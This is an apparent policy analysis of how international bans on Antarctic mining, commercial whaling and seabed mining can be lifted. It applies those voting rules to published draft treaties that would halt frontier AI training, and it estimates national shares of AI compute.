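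EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) calls these the first contentious proceedings before the tribunal's seabed judges. The orders showed that a company working with a non-member can still use the Authority's legal protections, but they did not decide whether the companies had broken their contracts. Eco-Business reports that the Council also extended a disputed exploration contract that month. It was probably the one held by the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary, since exploration contracts last fifteen years and that one dated from 2011.

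Members could also apply pressure through Article 137 of the convention, which forbids them to recognise rights over seabed minerals acquired outside its rules. If they enforced this strictly, the company might struggle to process or sell its metals abroad. Enforcement would matter less if the ships, refineries and buyers were all in the United States or in countries willing to cooperate with it.

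### What a seat would have offered

The 1994 agreement reserved one of the four consumers' seats for the United States without naming it, by offering the seat to the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect. From that seat, the United States could have blocked the mining code alone. With one other consumer, it could have prevented the rejection of any application that the commission recommended. It would have needed two other consumers to block an ordinary decision through their chamber.

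Forethought suggests that the United States stayed out because it wanted weighted voting. This fits American opposition to the original convention better than the American position since 1994. The United States signed the revised agreement and was a provisional member of the Authority until November 1998, when provisional membership expired. It has remained outside because the Senate has never given its consent. Consent requires two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 senators can keep the country out of a treaty even if the voting rule protects its interests.

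The United States has influenced the Authority's work without a vote. Carvalho had expected the mining code to take several more years, but in March 2026 she called on members to finish it by December, partly because of the American plans. Some experts feared that the rush would produce poor rules, and the campaigner Emma Wilson told Grist that a code "will not bring unilateral actors back". An outsider that can act alone can thus push members to relax or hurry their rules, even if the members expect it to ignore those rules.

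A country's membership also does not always bind the companies based there. Canada belongs to the Authority, but The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a permit under the American law through an American subsidiary, because only American citizens and companies can get one. An AI developer in a member state could likewise try to train its next model through a subsidiary in a country outside the halt. A frontier state that stayed outside would have an easier time than a seabed mining state, because the data centres would already be on its own territory.

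## Antarctic mining and whaling: two bans with a written rule for lifting them

The international bans on Antarctic mining and commercial whaling continue until enough states agree to lift them. On the seabed, by contrast, inaction can let a recommended mine go ahead. Whaling states have tried for decades to win a vote to lift the whaling ban. No state has yet tried to lift the Antarctic ban, and the special procedure for changing it becomes available only in 2048.

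### Article 25 of the Madrid Protocol

*The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, signed in Madrid in October 1991, forbids any activity relating to mineral resources except scientific research. The signatories had spent six years negotiating a convention that would have allowed mining under strict conditions. In 1989, Australia and France refused to support that convention, which could not take effect without them.

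Most of the power to change the ban belongs to the consultative parties, the states that make decisions at the regular Antarctic meetings. Under *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), these are the twelve original signatories and any later member that conducts substantial research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a scientific station. The twenty-six states that had this status when they adopted the Protocol have special rights under its Article 25 that the three newer consultative parties lack.

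| Step | What it takes | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the Protocol by the ordinary route, at any time | Unanimous agreement of the consultative parties | Any one of the 29 |
| Call a review conference, from January 2048 | A request from one consultative party | Nobody |
| Adopt a change at the conference | A majority of all parties, including 20 of the 26 founding states | Seven founding states, or half of all parties |
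| Bring the change into force | Ratification by 22 of the 29 consultative parties, including all 26 founding states | Any one founding state |

The ordinary amendment procedure remains available after 2048, so the review conference is an additional way to change the ban. Article 25 allows a request for a conference once fifty years have passed since the Protocol entered into force on 14 January 1998.

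Adopting a change at the conference requires a concurrent majority, counted once among all parties to the Protocol and once among a fixed group, the founding states. If the Protocol has 42 parties, a majority is 22, so a proposal supported by exactly 20 founding states needs two more votes from other parties. ASOC's *The Antarctic Treaty*, a guide from a coalition of environmental groups, mentions only a three-quarters majority of the consultative parties, which omits the count of all parties and makes the second group sound larger than it is.

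Ratification is much harder, because every founding state must agree. The other requirement, ratification by three-quarters of the consultative parties, is redundant for now, because three-quarters of 29 is 22 and there are more founding states than that. It would add something only if the number of consultative parties reached 35. A founding state can block a change alone by never ratifying it, whereas a donor in the Multilateral Fund needs three others from its group to block a decision.

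Article 25(5) also keeps the ban in place unless a binding legal regime for Antarctic mining is in force, with "an agreed means for determining whether, and if so, under which conditions" mining would be acceptable. Any proposal at a review conference to change the ban must include such a regime, which must protect the interests of both the states that claim Antarctic territory and the states that reject those claims. Members therefore cannot lift the ban before writing the safety rules. A halt agreement could similarly require any proposal to resume training to include a working system of inspections and licences.

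### The ban does not expire in 2048

The mining ban has no end date, although people often think it ends in 2048. If no state asks for a review, or if a conference meets and fails to agree, the ban continues. The World Economic Forum (2018) quoted the fifty-year clause and concluded that in 2048 the consultative parties could reject the ban and start extracting minerals. They could do so only after the adoption vote, the ratifications and agreement on a mining regime.

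The parties have tried to correct the mistaken belief that the Protocol expires in 2048. MercoPress (2016) reported that all 29 consultative parties had agreed to a US-initiated resolution to keep the mining ban "as a matter of highest priority", partly in response to inaccurate reports that the Protocol would expire. Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* confirms that the parties denied in the resolution that the Protocol expires in 2048. They repeated the point in a 2023 declaration in Helsinki, according to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*.

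After 2048, a conference can adopt a change to the ban by a three-quarters majority, over the objections of several states. Daily Maverick's *Revelations on Russia's Antarctic oil and gas hunt spark global attention* (2024) cites this majority and calls the claim that only consensus can change the ban "a dangerous half truth". But a single founding state can still prevent an adopted change from coming into force.

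### A way out for states that win the vote

A right to withdraw limits the founding states' veto. If a change to the mining ban has not entered into force within three years of its adoption, any party may give notice that it is leaving the Protocol, and its departure takes effect two years later. Daily Maverick (2025) reports that American negotiators insisted on a withdrawal clause, which it says applies from January 2048. But a conference would first have to adopt a change. Even if it did so at the start of 2048, a state could not give notice until 2051 or leave until 2053.

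Suppose a conference adopts a mining regime, and 25 founding states ratify it and one refuses. The ban stays in force, but after three years the others can start to leave the Protocol. Leaving would also free them from its rules on wildlife, waste and environmental assessment, so the state that refused could lose much more than the mining ban. This would give it a reason to ratify a regime it disliked.

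This exit does not help a state that cannot win the adoption vote. The Protocol allows no reservations and has no other withdrawal clause, so a state that wanted to mine but had few allies would have to accept the ban or defy the treaty.

### Whaling: three-quarters of the votes cast

The International Whaling Commission sets hunting limits in the Schedule, a set of regulations within the whaling treaty. Under the treaty, reproduced in Centre for International Law's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), each member has one vote. Changing the Schedule requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting, while most other decisions require a simple majority. Votes are not counted a second time by catch or by group, so landlocked Mongolia has the same voting power as Norway. Any government can join by notifying the United States, which holds the original treaty.

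All the early members had commercial whaling interests. Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, reports that membership grew between 1976 and 1982, mostly through wealthy countries with no commercial whaling. In 1982 the commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The table compares that vote with two later ones.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Support among votes cast | Result |
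|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982: moratorium on commercial whaling | 25 | 7 | 5 | 78% | Passed; needed 75% |
| 2006: declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary | 33 | 32 | 1 | 51% | Passed; needed a simple majority |
| 2018: Japan's plan to resume commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 2 | 40% | Failed; needed 75% |

The 1982 moratorium would have failed if two of the five states that abstained had voted against it, because support would have been just under 74 percent and it needed three-quarters. Lifting the moratorium also requires three-quarters, so opponents of whaling have since been able to keep it with slightly more than a quarter of the votes, the same share that whaling states had needed to prevent it.

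The moratorium clause in the Schedule had no end date, though Dippel describes the moratorium as a five-year measure that the commission extended in 1990. The clause called for a scientific assessment by 1990 at the latest, after which members would consider other catch limits. As with the Antarctic review, reaching that date would not by itself end the ban.

The commission's scientists later developed a cautious method for calculating catch limits. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but never put it into practice, because members could not agree on the accompanying inspection rules. By then many members opposed commercial whaling on principle, so evidence that a whale population could withstand a hunt would not change their votes. This could also happen with an AI halt. Some states might join to give safety researchers time, and others to stop frontier states from getting further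 ahead. Good safety results would satisfy only the first group, and the second could still vote to keep the halt.

Japan won a majority for the 2006 declaration, but the declaration could not change the Schedule. Lifting the moratorium would have taken 49 of the 65 votes cast. At the 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil, Japan proposed allowing commercial whaling of abundant species and letting a simple majority change some hunting rules. The proposal needed 51 of the 68 votes cast and got 27, so it would have failed under a simple majority too.

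### Objecting to a ban, or leaving it

The whaling treaty lets a state opt out of a change to the Schedule. Members normally have ninety days to object. If one does, the change is suspended for everyone for at least another ninety days so that others can decide whether to object too. It then applies to every state that has not objected. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention* (1951) records an early case, in which Australia objected to a change in the rules on sperm whales four days before the deadline.

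Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Japan later withdrew its objection under American pressure, which included a threat to its fishing in American waters. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

After that, Japan could not use the objection procedure to escape the ban, because states can object only to changes, and a failed proposal to lift the moratorium changes nothing. The procedure would not help opponents of whaling either if a vote to lift the moratorium succeeded. A state that objected would remain under the moratorium while everyone else resumed hunting. If an AI halt had the same procedure, non-frontier states that objected to lifting it would remain bound by their own promise not to train frontier models, but their objection would not bind anyone else.

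Japan continued to hunt under a different clause. Article VIII lets each government issue permits to kill whales for scientific research, on conditions it chooses. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, the parties decide together who may use a banned chemical for an essential purpose. By about 2000, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Money, influence and the future of the world's whales*, Japan was killing almost 600 whales a year under Article VIII. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that the permits for Japan's Antarctic programme did not meet the treaty's test of scientific research. Japan replaced that programme with a smaller one.

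A member can also leave the whaling treaty on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January. Japan announced its departure on 26 December 2018, left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It limited the hunt to its own territorial waters and economic zone and stopped whaling in the Antarctic. Japan caught fewer whales after leaving, at least at first. Its quota for 2020 was 383, compared with more than 600 a year under its last research permits.

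Iceland had not objected to the moratorium in 1982, so it was bound by it. It left the commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to the moratorium. Members accepted the reservation by 19 votes to 18, which freed Iceland from the ban even though it could not win the three-quarters of votes needed to lift it.

### Whether aid bought votes

Japan spent years trying to win within the commission before leaving it. Joji Morishita, a Japanese fisheries official, told The Christian Science Monitor that Japan could either bring in new members or persuade its opponents, and that persuading them was very difficult. Both sides recruited new members. Opinio Juris' *Whale Wars* (2005) reported that Togo, Gambia and Nauru had recently joined on Japan's side, while Britain and Australia had been recruiting opponents of whaling.

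Critics accused Japan of paying for votes with development aid. In July 2001, shortly before the commission met in London, the Japanese fisheries official Masayuki Komatsu told Australian television that Japan lacked military power and relied on "diplomatic communication and Overseas Development Assistance", according to Inter Press Service. He denied buying votes the following year. His denial, published in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), quoted a comparison in which India, an opponent of whaling, received 187 times as much aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines. But India had nearly ten thousand times as many people, so St Vincent received about fifty times as much per person. Small islands often receive more aid per person, so this doesn't prove that Japan bought St Vincent's vote.

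Dippel tested the accusation more carefully. He used the commission's voting records from 1991 to 2006 to identify when countries that received aid joined the pro-whaling side. In most of his tests, a country counted as pro-whaling in any year it voted with Japan on more than three-quarters of the proposals. He then used aid data covering 148 countries, beginning in 1982, to compare changes in a country's aid from Japan with changes in its aid from Britain, France and the United States, which opposed whaling. An unrelated event that made a country more attractive to donors generally should have raised its aid from both sides.

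In the full sample, countries received about $11 more per person from Japan in years when they voted with it, compared with Japan's average of about $7 across all recipients. Aid from the three anti-whaling donors was about $8 to $12 lower. Dippel also found that Japanese aid rose only after a country joined the pro-whaling side. It was about $9 per person higher one year after the switch and $18 higher from the second year on. For a country of 70,000 people, such as Dominica, $18 per person would be about $1.3 million a year.

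The evidence that anti-whaling donors punished countries for switching sides is weaker. Aid from these donors had started to fall three or four years before countries switched. When Dippel allowed for that trend in the full sample, the apparent punishment disappeared. Some countries may therefore have moved toward Japan because they were already losing aid from other donors.

The timing fits vote-buying by Japan, but the data are observational, and a government could have changed sides for its own reasons and received more aid afterwards. A few small Caribbean islands account for much of the result. The effect for Japan was also less certain when Dippel measured aid in proportional terms. Since contested voting largely stopped in 2007, his data cannot show whether aid influenced the 2018 vote.

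Earlier studies are harder to rely on. In *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy*, Miller and Dolsak (2007) examined whether votes in the commission affected Japanese aid. Strand and Tuman examined the same question for very small states in Latin America and the Caribbean in a 2009 working paper. Dippel objects that both studies looked only at Japanese aid and only at commission members. He also reports that neither result held when he repeated the analysis with controls for lasting differences between countries. These criticisms may not apply to another article on the subject that Strand and Tuman published in 2012.

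Even if aid did buy votes, it did not buy enough to lift the moratorium. By 2005 the pro-whaling side included 25 aid recipients, about 65 percent of those in the commission. Dippel notes that the pro-whaling side still never came close to two-thirds, which he gives as the threshold. The treaty actually requires three-quarters. With 41 members opposed, as in 2018, Japan would have needed 123 votes to lift the ban, 96 more than it had. The commission had only 89 members.

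Extra votes were much more useful for blocking proposals. Inter Press Service reported that small nations, including Caribbean ones, joined Japan, Norway and others to defeat a proposed South Pacific whale sanctuary for the second year running. Because the sanctuary needed three-quarters of the votes, slightly more than a quarter was enough to block it.

Dippel suggests that rules counting both states and population might be better than one vote per state, but he does not test this. The benefit would depend on what the vote buyer wants. A population count would make it harder to pass a proposal with the votes of a few tiny states. A buyer could still use those votes to block a proposal, because it would have to win both counts. A frontier state that wanted to prolong a halt while it caught up with a rival could find such votes especially good value.

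### When a state keeps losing

The two bans leave a state that wants to resume the activity with very different choices.

| | Antarctic mining | Commercial whaling |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the ban at the start | No reservations allowed | A member may object within a set period |
| Permission for research | The ban exempts scientific research | Each government issues its own permits |
| Leaving after a failed lifting vote | No right to leave | Any year, with about six months' notice |
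| Leaving after a successful vote that does not take effect | Notice after three years, departure two years later | The ordinary right to leave applies |
| Effect of new members | They count toward the majority of all parties but cannot get a founding state's veto | Each has a full vote |

The Antarctic rule gives a losing state a reason to keep negotiating, because it can leave lawfully only after most of the others have agreed to change the ban. The rule also fixes the list of founding states, so neither side can gain control by recruiting small states. However, a state with a reasonable case for lifting the ban could lose indefinitely.

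No state has seriously tested this arrangement. Members have given up little by obeying the ban so far, because mining in Antarctica would be difficult and expensive. The Daily Maverick (2024) warns that the ban is not permanent just because it has no expiry date. A valuable discovery in Antarctica could make a state less willing to obey a rule it had no lawful way to escape.

The whaling treaty allowed Japan to leave, and the moratorium survived its departure. Few countries want to hunt whales, so the others did not need to follow Japan to protect an industry. If one frontier state left an AI halt, the others might react less calmly. Each would worry that a rival was gaining a lead, and six months' notice would give them time to prepare to leave too.

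## Who could lift a halt under the published AI proposals

Three published drafts are detailed enough to show who could loosen limits on AI training. Two would halt frontier training, and the third would concentrate it in one international project. All three set their limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations a computer performs while training a model. Members could end a halt without repealing it, by raising the limit until it no longer stopped anyone. The rule for changing the limit therefore matters at least as much as the rule for amending the treaty.

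### An agreement run by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that superintelligent AI built with present methods would most likely be catastrophic. In November 2025 its staff published a full draft agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval.

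An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would handle the details, and each council member could veto its decisions.

| Decision | Who starts it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a training limit | The director-general | The United States or China |
| Change a limit in an emergency | The director-general, with immediate effect | Either country, once thirty days have passed |
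| Exempt a kind of training from the ban | The technical body | The United States or China |
| Approve a single run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The state where it would take place | An American or a Chinese inspector |
| Amend the agreement | The council | The United States or China |

The council's only members are the United States and China, so its consensus rule works like group majorities with one state in each group. Neither can outvote the other, and the other parties have no vote on the council. Those parties can recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years, and the council may invite some of them to its discussions. An amendment takes effect for every party as soon as the United States and China agree on it, so the two could lift the halt against the wishes of all the others.

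Scher and colleagues give two reasons for keeping the council small. They think decision-making power should reflect the fact that no agreement would work without both countries, and they argue that an agreement is most flexible when few parties must consent to changes. Other states with power or leverage over AI development might join the council later, although MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes its membership as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two countries. Changes to the governance structure need an amendment, so either country could probably keep a third one out.

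The council's consensus rule is less unusual than its size. According to Forethought, unanimity is found mainly in smaller and security-related organisations, where it makes states more willing to join and comply. The argument about flexibility is weaker, because two states can act quickly when they agree but have nobody to break the tie when they disagree.

Scher and colleagues say that the consensus rule protects the halt from short-term pressure to relax it. This holds if at least one of the two governments resists the pressure, but nothing in the revision procedure stops them if both want to resume training. The draft's introduction suggests conditions for lifting the halt, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. But the article on revision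 doesn't include these conditions, so the two governments could lift the halt without meeting any of them.

#### Loosening the halt by doing nothing

The vetoes also apply to tighter limits, which may be needed because a fixed limit can become weaker over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years after a halt began, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 27 times as much compute at the start.

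The draft restricts the research behind this trend, so the actual drift should be slower. Any remaining drift would favour a state that wanted a weaker halt, since that state would only need to veto reductions in the limit. The director-general could cut the limit at once if delay posed a security risk, but the cut would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

The draft does not require emergency changes to lower the limit, though its condition that "inaction poses a security risk" suggests that they are meant to. A director-general who thought members urgently needed a more capable model for defence might read the condition as allowing an increase. The old limit would return after thirty days, but a model trained in the meantime would still exist.

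Exemptions are another way to loosen the ban without amending it. The technical body could allow training above 10²⁴ FLOP for medicine, self-driving vehicles, or any other purpose the director-general considered safe. The exemption would stand unless the council acted, as with a recommended mining plan at the Seabed Authority. Under the AI proposal, though, one objection from the United States or China would stop it.

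#### Leaving without regaining the right to train

A party can withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. During that year it must give up or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. Afterwards, the remaining parties can impose sanctions if it tries to build superintelligence, and as a last resort attack its data centres. A state that left this agreement would have no accepted right to resume training, whereas Japan was free to resume commercial whaling once it left the whaling treaty.

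These terms would be much easier to enforce against a small state than against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that effective barriers to withdrawal are hard to create, and cite North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. If either of these two council members left, the other would have to choose between confronting a nuclear power and letting the halt fail. Because both countries could leave in practice, they would have bargaining power that the other parties lack.

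### A fifteen-member council without vetoes

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came with a draft treaty on its website. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is meant as an illustration, and its writers say they are not well versed in international law. MIRI's later draft shares much of its wording, including the thirty-day emergency power, but has a very different voting rule.

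Under *Article III* of the book's draft, five of the fifteen council seats go to the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. The other ten go to elected members from different regions, who serve two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

When the director-general proposes a change to a training limit, the council has 24 hours to seek consensus. If it fails, a majority of the members present and voting decides. At least ten members must attend.

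| Members present | Members abstaining | Votes needed to raise a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | 8 |
| 12 | None | 7 |
| 10 | None | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |

The last row assumes that members who abstain count as present but not as voting. The number could fall further if more members abstained. Attendance could realistically be low, because a vote can be held a day after a proposal is made. In the GEF, by contrast, abstentions and absences never lower the number of votes a proposal needs.

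When all fifteen members vote, eight of the ten elected members can raise the limit even if all five permanent members object. The permanent members can raise it with the votes of three elected members. The United States and China together need six other votes, and either could be bound by a halt that the other and seven more members refused to lift.

The frontier states would have more to fear from failing to get the halt lifted than from failing to keep it in place. If the council raised the limit against their wishes, they could still decline to train larger models, and most other states would lack the chips to train them. But if the frontier states wanted to resume and could not get eight votes, the treaty would forbid them to use chips they already had.

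#### Three obstacles to a quick majority

A majority of the council cannot raise a limit on its own, because the text gives the director-general the power to propose changes. If the director-general refused to propose an increase, its supporters would need a two-thirds majority to recall the director-general and another to appoint a replacement. When all fifteen members vote, two-thirds is ten votes, which is also the number of elected members. Six members could therefore block the removal of a director-general who refused to loosen the halt.

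Opponents of lifting the halt could also boycott the meeting. A meeting needs ten of the council's fifteen members, so six absentees could prevent a vote they would otherwise lose nine to six. The treaty gives the five permanent members no collective veto, but they could block every decision by persuading one elected member to join a boycott. This would be a crude way to protect the halt, since it would also stop the council from approving inspections and keeping emergency cuts in force.

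The procedure for amendments is stricter. *Article XIV* requires a third of the parties to support an amendment before the others formally consider it, and it requires every party to accept the amendment. If the council recommends the amendment, a party that says nothing for ninety days counts as accepting. In a treaty with 150 parties, an amendment would need the support of 50 to be considered, and any single party could defeat it.

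The draft requires an amendment for a fundamental change to an article's purpose or to the voting procedures, but lets the council change technical definitions by majority. It is unclear whether a large increase in a training limit would count as fundamental or technical. Doubling the limit looks like a technical update, but multiplying it by a million would in effect end the ban. Supporters of resuming training would call the increase technical, because it would then need only eight votes, while opponents would call it fundamental, because any one of them could then block it. The two articles do not specify who would decide.

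MIRI's later draft makes a similar distinction between technical and fundamental changes, but the distinction has little effect on who can block a change, because the United States and China must both accept either kind.

### Forethought's two counts for a joint project

Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) comes closer to a concurrent majority. It proposes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, so the halt would apply to everyone except the project itself. The votes would mostly concern how the project develops and releases its models.

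The model for the proposal is Intelsat, an organisation that ran a global satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* explains that Intelsat's member states had votes in proportion to their use of the system. In the AGI project, votes would be allocated by share of ownership. The United States would own 52 percent, and eight other founders would own 15 percent between them: Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea. Countries that refrained from unauthorised frontier training would receive 10 percent, and other investors could buy the remaining 23 percent.

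Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. A major decision, such as releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The count of founders covers only those nine countries, chosen for their existing intelligence-sharing arrangements or their importance to the supply of chips, whereas the GEF's count of states includes every participant.

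The table assumes that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders have equal shares.

| In favour | Share of votes | Founders | Result for a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States alone | 52% | 1 | Fails both counts |
| The United States and five other founders | 61% | 6 | Fails on votes |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | Fails on votes |
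| Everyone except four of the smaller founders | 92.5% | 5 | Fails on founders |
| Everyone except the countries and investors outside the founding group | 67% | 9 | Passes |

The United States can block a major decision alone, and any four founders can block one together. The non-founding states, which are most of the world's states, could not block one even if they all agreed, because they have 33 percent of the votes and blocking a two-thirds majority takes slightly more than 33.3 percent.

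China would be among the outsiders. Forethought wants China to invest but presumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder. That arrangement might suit a project led by the United States and its allies, but in a halt it would leave one of the two leading AI powers with no vote in the second count and too few votes in the first to block anything alone.

#### When the first count stops working

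The American share of the votes could exceed 52 percent in practice, because companies may buy shares but cannot vote them, and the 23 percent meant for investors would be sold in stages. The proposal is also unclear about whether non-members could vote their part of the 10 percent reserved for well-behaved countries.

If the investors' shares carried no votes yet, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent. If the reserved shares carried no votes either, it would have 52 of 67, or 78 percent. In either case, the United States would meet the two-thirds majority alone if the project measured it against the votes that members could actually cast, and the other founders would be protected only by the count of founders.

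The proposal's summary and table of rules include that second count, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. If negotiators used that text at the start of the project, before outside countries had bought shares, the United States could make even major decisions on its own. The note describes itself as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications, so the omission may be an oversight.

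The decision most like a lifting vote would probably not be subject to either count. Members would need the project's permission to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, and the project could change that limit as it learned more. The list of major decisions includes neither granting permission nor changing the limit. If that list is complete, a simple majority would decide both, and the United States could raise the limit for everyone or approve a single American training run without any other country's support.

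A commenter on the LessWrong forum, where Forethought also posted the note, objected that the proposal would give the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, 67 percent of the votes and control of every major decision. But all nine founders together hold that 67 percent, and the Five Eyes are one short of the six founders needed for the second count. The objection would be much stronger against the appendix, which has no second count.

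#### Rules built into the machines

Forethought's proposal would restrain the United States through technical controls as well as votes. The project would, if possible, encrypt its models' weights and divide the pieces among the founders, so that six founders would have to cooperate to use the weights. Four founders that lost a vote unlawfully could still withhold their pieces. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, half of which would be outside the United States.

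Giving each founder a switch creates a stronger veto than anything in the voting rule. New Zealand, with perhaps 2 percent of the votes, could stop the project's computers by itself. The note concedes that the United States might not accept this, and suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. A founder could then withdraw its support without being able to stop everyone else.

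### How other AI proposals handle the question

A limited search found no AI proposal that would require group majorities or a double majority to lift a halt. Most proposals give more detail on where to set a limit than on who may change it.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023. The proposed limits on training compute ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and several proposals called for revising the limit regularly. The treaty proposed in Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would keep its moratorium until experts and policymakers were confident that advanced systems were safe. According to the review, its parties would meet at least once a year to reconsider the limit. If experts and some governments disagreed about safety, the outcome would depend on the majority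 required at that meeting, which the review does not report.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty instead of a general halt. Developers could train models above a compute limit under close supervision, but member states would have to pause a project if AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, found its risks unacceptable. The institutes would also set and revise the limit.

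This moves the decision from diplomats to technical experts, who would still need a voting rule. The proposal does not explain what would happen if the American institute approved a model and the British one judged it too dangerous. Institutes are also spread unevenly among states. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, although several Chinese bodies did similar work, and most non-frontier states had none. A majority of institutes would therefore represent far fewer countries than a majority of the treaty's members.

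Proposals focused on enforcement tend not to specify the decision rule. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) covers the technical and legal means of stopping training runs above a critical limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes extra scrutiny for runs above a "multilaterally agreed compute threshold", which could mean a threshold agreed unanimously or by a narrow majority.

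The most direct comparison of voting rules is in Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which describes AI chips with a secure processor that could verify how their owners used them and enforce agreed rules. States would need a way to update those rules. Aarne and Petrie consider giving certain approvers a veto over each update, or requiring a supermajority of weighted votes instead. They also discuss letting updates expire and having the chips fall back on a baseline set of rules.

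A weighted supermajority is a single count, so it would not separately protect states with few chips. But the chips would accept only an approved update, so a government that lost the vote could not ignore the result unless it had a large stock of ordinary chips or could break the chips' security. The fallback rules would apply unless an update was approved, so their content would determine whether supporters or opponents of the halt needed the votes.

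## The two rules applied to a vote on lifting an AI halt

No published proposal appears to apply either the GEF's double majority or the Multilateral Fund's group majorities to an AI halt, so this analysis is original. It assumes that all 193 UN members have joined the halt and that all of them vote. The double majority also requires a figure for each state's share of the world's compute.

### Estimates of national compute

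Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the newest estimate. The research organisation reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for the other 191 states.

Epoch AI estimated that a year earlier, in May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large AI chip clusters and China had 15 percent. The two estimates count different things, so the difference between 15 and 10 percent doesn't show that China's share fell.

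The new figures rest mainly on customs records. Epoch could trace the chips because companies package almost all advanced ones in Taiwan, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). According to the same report, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, almost twice its share by performance, because many of its chips are weaker models. Treaty drafters would have to specify whether to count chips by number or by performance.

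China's share is the less certain of the two. Epoch estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s (a standard Nvidia chip) into China through 2025. Its middle estimate would be about a third of all Chinese compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treated the Chinese figures in Epoch's older cluster data as lower bounds. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US compute at roughly 16 times China's, whereas Epoch's new shares imply about seven times.

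*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that a chip's location also doesn't determine who uses it, because companies can rent computing capacity from abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026 came from such rentals. If Epoch's 10 percent covers only the other four-fifths, China's full share is 12.5 percent. Another ChinaTalk piece that month, *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, put rentals at two-fifths, which would make China's share about 17 percent.

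These uncertainties hardly affect the American result. Even in 2022–24, the United States received 60 to 63 percent of new compute each year, according to Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that reports Epoch's yearly figures. In the first half of 2026, the US share was 78 percent.

### 60 percent of states and 60 percent of compute

Under a GEF-type rule, lifting the halt would take the votes of 116 of 193 states (60 percent is 115.8), so any 78 could block it. The states in favour would also have to hold 60 percent of the compute.

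The United States can pass the compute test alone and can block any proposal alone, because the other 192 states together hold only 28 percent of the compute. It could lift the halt with the support of 115 states that own no AI chips, even if China, Japan and the whole European Union voted against.

The compute count gives China almost no power to block a decision. A state needs more than 40 percent to block one alone, so even a 15 percent share would not have been enough. China can defeat a proposal to lift the halt that the United States supports only if 77 other states also oppose it.

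The GEF avoids this outcome because no donor is large enough to do without the others. A double majority of states and compute would protect "the states with the chips" as a group only if several of them had comparable amounts of it.

### Capping weights or raising the threshold

One repair is to cap the weight of any single state. The cap has to limit the state's share of the total that remains after members discard the excess. If members instead counted only 40 points of American compute, the total would fall to 68 points, and the United States would still have 59 percent of it.

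The other fix is to raise the compute threshold. Raising it to 72 percent or less would change nothing, because the United States would still meet it alone. The table shows who could defeat a proposal on the compute count, based on Epoch's newest shares. The requirement of 116 states stays the same throughout.

| Compute rule | Weights: US, China, all others | US blocks alone | China blocks alone | All others together block |
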